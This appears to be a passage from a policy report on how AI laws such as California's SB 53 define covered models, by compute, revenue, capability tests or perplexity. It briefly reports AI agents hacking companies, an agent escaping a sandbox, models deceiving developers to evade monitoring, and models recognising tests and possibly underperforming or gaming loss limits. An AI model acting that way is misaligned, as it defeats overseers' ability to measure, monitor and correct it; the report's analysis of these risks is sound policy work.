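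Lowering the threshold may not have been enough to make such an incident reportable. Under the definitions in the committee's analysis, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A website attack that hurt nobody could fall outside the definition even if the model took 10^27 operations to train.

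### The dispute over a threshold of 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it called the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers' models. The number became controversial after Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for federal safety legislation in November.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that the proposed threshold is about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, so rules meant for the most advanced AI would reach startups and independent developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Because much of the cost of compliance is fixed, large laboratories can absorb it more easily than small ones, which could give companies like Anthropic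 an advantage.

Computing prices support part of this objection. At 2026 prices, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $5.6 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. The objection is much weaker if the law keeps its revenue test. The table applies four possible rules to four invented developers.

| Developer | SB 53 today | SB 53 with 10^25 for everyone | SB 53 with 10^25 for large developers only | Research spending above $1 billion |
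|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company: 3×10^26 FLOP, $20 billion revenue, $10 billion on research | All duties | All duties | All duties | Covered |
| Efficient company: 6×10^25 FLOP, $5 billion revenue, $3 billion on research | None | All duties | All duties | Covered |
| New laboratory: 2×10^26 FLOP, $40 million revenue, $1.5 billion on research | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Covered |
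| Startup: 2×10^25 FLOP, $30 million revenue, $80 million on research | None | Lighter duties | None | Not covered |

The startup has no duties under the version for large developers. Even if the lower number applied to everyone, the startup would mainly have to publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents. Sacks's argument would be stronger against a federal law that required audits or licences based on compute alone, and the two sides may partly be describing different laws.

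The lower threshold could still affect a startup later. If its revenue passed $500 million or a larger company bought control of it, the startup would take on the full duties for models that current law does not cover.

The reply to Sacks is that a threshold of 10^26 operations misses powerful models, and the best evidence for this is McCandlish's disclosure four days later. Sacks infers a large gap in capability from a hundredfold gap in compute, which is unreliable if some frontier models of 2026 took less than 10^26 operations. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and so has more models between the two thresholds. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, but it doesn't answer the objection about fixed costs, which a company of Anthropic's size can pay.

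The new number would also go out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every nine months, a threshold of 10^25 operations set in December 2026 would, by mid-2029, correspond to the capability that takes 10^26 operations now. This would happen sooner if AI speeds up the research.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute for which Maldonado writes, would adopt neither number. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the existing thresholds and calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. Under the proposal, Congress would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly with advice from companies. This would replace an outdated number, but dangerous capabilities are harder to measure, and regulators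 would first need to agree on the tests.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, puts more weight on the duties a law imposes than on how it defines what it covers. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Light duties reduce the burden on companies that the law covers by accident, but developers of models it misses still don't have to disclose anything.

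Carnegie has published more than one view. Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper favours regulating companies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53 by a group led by Scott Singer, counts the decision about which companies the law should cover among the early choices that will shape California's management of AI risk for years. It treats SB 53 as a first step whose main benefit is better evidence for later laws. Anthropic's compute disclosure is evidence of that kind, although the company made it voluntarily and not under SB 53.

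### California's review of its definitions

In its yearly review of the three definitions, first due by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must consider five factors:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, aligning with any federal definition as far as this is consistent with the law's purposes;
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
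- whether a developer can tell, before training or releasing a model, that the law will cover it;
- how complicated it is to work out who is covered, with a preference for simpler tests;
- whether anyone besides the developer can verify the answer.

The last three criteria are easier to meet with facts that are easy to measure. Revenue meets all three well, although a private company need not publish its accounts. Compute is hard to verify, and measured capability gives little advance notice.

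None of the five concerns how well a definition identifies dangerous models. That question falls under the department's general instruction to make the definitions reflect technological developments and the scientific literature, and to keep them focused on models and developers at the frontier. The department could rely on that instruction to recommend a lower threshold.

The department stopped accepting public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before the disclosure, so commenters could not take it into account. Under the first factor, if Congress enacted a threshold of 10^26, as in the Great American AI Act draft, or one of 10^25, the department would have to align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

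A second Californian review has concentrated on duties. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September after incidents in which AI agents hacked other companies, asked the state's Government Operations Agency about four possible changes:

- placing independent auditors inside large frontier developers;
- having outsiders verify companies' safety reports;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models;
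- adding loss-of-control incidents to those that companies must report.

Each question relies on the existing categories of developer or model, and none is about the compute or revenue threshold. The last question would help with cases like the Hugging Face incident only if the model involved was above the compute threshold.

The agency published its response, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes state standards that "all AI companies" would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training, development and release. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its successors.

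Taken literally, "all AI companies" would remove both of SB 53's thresholds. The forty-person firm with the sepsis alert would need independent testing of a model that a laptop can train, on top of FDA's requirements. But the announcement also refers to oversight for "powerful AI models", and the order behind the report concerned frontier developers, so the agency may have meant all frontier developers, regardless of revenue. In that case, low sales would no longer limit the duties of the new laboratory in the table, and the efficient company would still have no duties unless the legislature also changed the compute threshold.

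## Measured capability as a trigger, 2023 to 2026

The leading AI companies began applying capability triggers to themselves three years before Sam McCandlish asked regulators, in December 2026, to consider what models can do as well as their compute. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company names dangerous abilities, tests new models for them, and commits to particular safeguards once a model has such an ability or comes close. The safeguards include protecting model weights against theft, blocking dangerous answers and delaying a release.

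### Thresholds the companies set for themselves

All three frameworks have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In the 2025 versions, a model crossed Anthropic's threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and OpenAI's if it helped as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's threshold was AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate.

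The company gives the model research tasks and compares the results with what its staff can do. Its leaders then judge whether the model has crossed one of these thresholds. Since no test score defines the thresholds, they are standards in Kaplow's terms, and the test results are only evidence for the leaders' judgment.

Evidence that a model has a dangerous capability is often inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards it had reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies taking the same precaution in 2025, and reports that 12 companies published or updated a safety framework that year.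 A company can settle doubtful cases this way because it is binding only itself, but a statute would have to state who bears the burden of proof.

### What a law would have to specify

An AI law with a capability trigger would have to specify a test, a score, a tester and a date. Safety rules for flammable liquids similarly specify the laboratory apparatus as well as the temperature, because a liquid usually catches fire at a higher temperature when heated in an open cup than in a closed one.

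Suppose a law required extra security for any model that solves at least 30 of 50 secret hacking tasks. A model with a 64 percent chance of solving each task would solve 32 on average, so the law should cover it. But it would solve fewer than 30 in about 23 percent of runs. A developer who could run the test three times and report the lowest result would have a better than even chance of avoiding the requirement. The law would also have to fix the number of runs and how to combine their results.

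The choice of tester also matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers could not check them. A government laboratory with a duty of secrecy could use such evidence to enforce a law, though the public would still have to trust its judgement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

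Setting the date when a duty begins is difficult because nobody can test a model before it exists. By the time a score triggers a duty to protect the weights, the developer may have stored them for weeks on poorly protected computers. Testing can itself be risky. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for training.

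In its first policy, Anthropic dealt with the delay by committing to test models during training, after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms) and at least every three months. A developer that tested at 10^25 FLOP would test again at 4×10^25 and 1.6×10^26. It would also have to set the trigger somewhat below the dangerous level to have safeguards ready in time, so the trigger would cover some models that never become dangerous.

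If a law required tests only before release, they would come too late for models that a company uses internally. Charts that Anthropic published on 4 December include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above the best model Anthropic sells.

### The tools around the model

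A model's score depends partly on its setup, which includes the instructions, software tools and computing budget that testers give it. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on it with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. Those figures come from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, as quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard setup. A legal threshold of 75 percent on the standard setup would therefore cover Fable but not Astra, despite Astra's perfect score with the adapted setup.

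A test of hacking would have the same problem as ARC-AGI-3, which doesn't measure anything dangerous. Regulators should want results from the strongest setup, since an attacker will choose the best tools available. But nobody knows on the day of the test which setup is strongest, and a better tool released six months later can raise the score without any change to the model. Even a prompt can matter, as when chatbots gave device-like medical advice despite instructions not to.

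OpenAI had a strong incentive to help its model reach 100 percent on a public puzzle test. If a high score brought legal duties, a developer would instead have reason to leave the setup as it was, and the regulator would need its own engineers to find a better one.

Scores can also overstate what a model can do. SWE-bench Verified tests AI agents on fixing faults in real software and checks the results automatically. A study in METR's *Notes* (2026) found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. A trigger based on the pass rate alone would therefore overstate how useful the agents are.

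### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor studied a related skill for METR by having AI agents explore 36 tests of capability and 19 tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to METR's *Notes*, recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

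A model's ability to recognise a test is a serious problem for a law that uses capability as a trigger, because the trigger fails if the model deliberately does badly. Recognising a test does not mean that a model will do this, and the study did not set out to measure whether models do. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI regulator could similarly compare a model's test results with its behaviour in ordinary use, but only after people had started using it.

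Before release, testers can train the model further on the dangerous task, which should bring out any ability the model has but has not shown. This requires access to the weights and can also teach the model something it did not know. A regulator would then have to decide whether the law covers what a model does or what it could do after a little more training.

### Tests that models outgrow

MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, came out in 2020, when the best language model scored 43.9 percent. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93 percent is impossible without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. Models improved much faster on ARC-AGI-3. The best models scored under 1 percent when ARC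 Prize launched it in March 2026, and one reached 100 percent eight months later.

Saturation, when every new model passes a test, makes the test useless for ranking models but is less of a problem when the test is a trigger. If every new model can explain how to make a nerve agent, a test for that ability should flag them all. But if a test measures general skill as a proxy for danger, a saturated test no longer separates the models that need safeguards from the rest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

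One response is to combine many tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's version of it, explains that both use item response theory, a statistical method that places models and tests on one scale. In its simplest form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 percent, and two units raise it to 88 percent. Statisticians can estimate a model's ability from any reasonable selection of tests, so they can add harder tests without resetting the scale.

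A law could set a limit on such an index, but adding tests changes the estimates, so the law would have to fix a version or let the index's maintainers in effect change the limit. The index also measures general ability, so a model with no knowledge of viruses could exceed the limit because it is good at mathematics, while a specialised biology model would score very low.

### How perplexity works

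On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing developers by their models' perplexity, a measure that needs no test questions. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, included the measure in a proposal for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ", as Constantin reports.

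Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose the passage has four tokens, and the model gave the ones that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256. Perplexity is the inverse of that product, 256, with the root taken for the number of tokens, here the fourth:

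perplexity = 256^(1/4) = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the pretraining loss, and lower is better.

OpenAI puts the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

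Perplexity avoids several weaknesses of capability tests because it does not depend on tools or prompts, and the test text can be new every time. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, thought it was a much better guide than compute alone.

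OpenAI's proposal is still incomplete as a legal trigger. It names a measure, but Constantin notes that it does not set the first limit or specify who would check compliance. It also does not give the consequences for a company that broke the rule. OpenAI would tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, and someone would have to turn that standard into a number. The number is hard to choose because, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's chart, nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which value.

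### METR's reading of the loss data

OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for 13 models, measured on text from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A legislature that set a limit based on the old rate would have expected years to prepare safeguards.

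The cause of the acceleration is disputed. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. On this account, the company fixed the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power it already had. The acceleration would then be partly a one-time catch-up and a poor basis for forecasts. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, according to *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used little test text.

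Two indices of test performance also do not show the break from trend that appears in OpenAI's perplexity data. METR researchers tried to explain the difference in a note of 5 December. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes their hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Until somebody settles the matter, a regulator's view of whether AI progress has sped up will depend on the measure it uses.

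### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the number through their choice of training methods and evaluation format. A limit on loss would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model.

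oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's index. The last two columns apply two imaginary limits to them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Limit: no loss below 0.89 | Limit: no score above 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Stopped |
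| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Stopped |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Stopped | Allowed |

The limit on loss stops only GPT-4.5 and allows the two most capable models. Anthropic's models show the same gap between loss and capability on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

These examples come from a period when OpenAI's loss had barely changed. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining, so nearly all the progress came from later training. Loss has been falling quickly since then, and Anthropic's internal model of November improved sharply on both measures. Kaplan's figures therefore show that a limit on loss can miss large improvements, but they don't show that loss has stopped mattering.

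### Gaming the number

The most practical difficulty is comparing loss between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure it on their own data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Even on identical text, loss per token depends on how a company divides the text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 225. If one company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their losses per token are 0.9 and 1.125. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.225 for both, so a shared rule could remove the tokenization problem.

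Deliberate manipulation is harder to remove. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. A less obvious version would also work. If one token in a thousand contained a Z and the model gave each of these a probability of 10^−40, its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.09. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 would then score 0.85 and be as useful as before to anyone who didn't need the letter.

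Larsen and colleagues think outside auditors would probably catch blatant tricks by reading the training code and data, and by briefly training the model to recover the hidden ability. They are less sure about honest changes of method, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, which change what the usual measure means. They also expect companies to keep finding better algorithms while a limit holds, and to use them all at once when it is lifted or broken. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic raises a similar concern. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because even a temporary delay gains time and companies could correct the standard later.

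### Compute first, tests second

Heim and Koessler advised using compute to determine which developers must test their models, and the test results to determine most of the duties. This separates two decisions that a single threshold combines.

The table applies such a rule to five of the invented models from earlier in this report. Developers must test general models above 10^25 FLOP and biology models above 10^23 FLOP, and the full duties apply to any model that gives real help with an attack.

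| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Must the developer test it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 3×10^26 | Yes | Full duties |
| Invoice reader | 2×10^26 | Yes | Depends on the model underneath |
| Biology model | 5×10^23 | Yes | Full duties |
| Distilled student | 9×10^24 | No | No duties, whatever it can do |
| Sepsis alert | Far below either line | No | Left to medical-device law |

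Whether the law covers the invoice reader depends on whether it requires testing the product as sold or the underlying model. The distilled student model is not covered unless a regulator can also designate smaller models, as the European Commission can.

Missing a dangerous model is much worse than testing a harmless one, so the threshold for testing should be lower than one that triggers heavy duties directly. How low depends on what testing costs. A $200,000 round of tests would add about 4 percent to the training bill of a startup that spent $5.6 million, while a $3 million round would add more than 50 percent. Running cheap automated tests on every model above the threshold, and expensive expert tests only on those that score high, would keep the added cost closer to 4 percent.

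In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers who criticise compute thresholds, argue for clear criteria because a qualitative test with many parts would leave companies uncertain and discourage innovation. They also fear that developers will stop training at the threshold and sell less reliable models. A two-stage rule eases both worries somewhat. Only companies that know they are above the threshold face the uncertain part of the rule, and crossing the threshold triggers a test instead of the full duties, so developers gain less by staying below it.

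Some two-level rules use compute thresholds at both levels. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a US Treasury rule on American investment in Chinese AI companies, which requires notice of certain deals above 10^23 FLOP and prohibits certain deals above 10^25, or 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological data. An investor therefore cannot escape the prohibition by showing that a model is harmless.

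California's SB 53 is closer to a two-stage design. Developers are subject to the full duties based on their compute and revenue, and each company's own thresholds then determine many of its safeguards. The state did not have to write any tests, but a company that sets its thresholds high commits itself to less. Legislators could keep the first stage and have a public body set baseline thresholds for the second.

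Perplexity could also strengthen the first stage. If developers had to test any model with either high training compute or low perplexity, the rule would cover some models that better algorithms had made powerful with little compute. A developer would learn a model's perplexity only after pretraining, but still before reinforcement learning and release. Testing once at that point would not be enough, because o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. The developer would have to test again after reinforcement learning and after any substantial change to the model.
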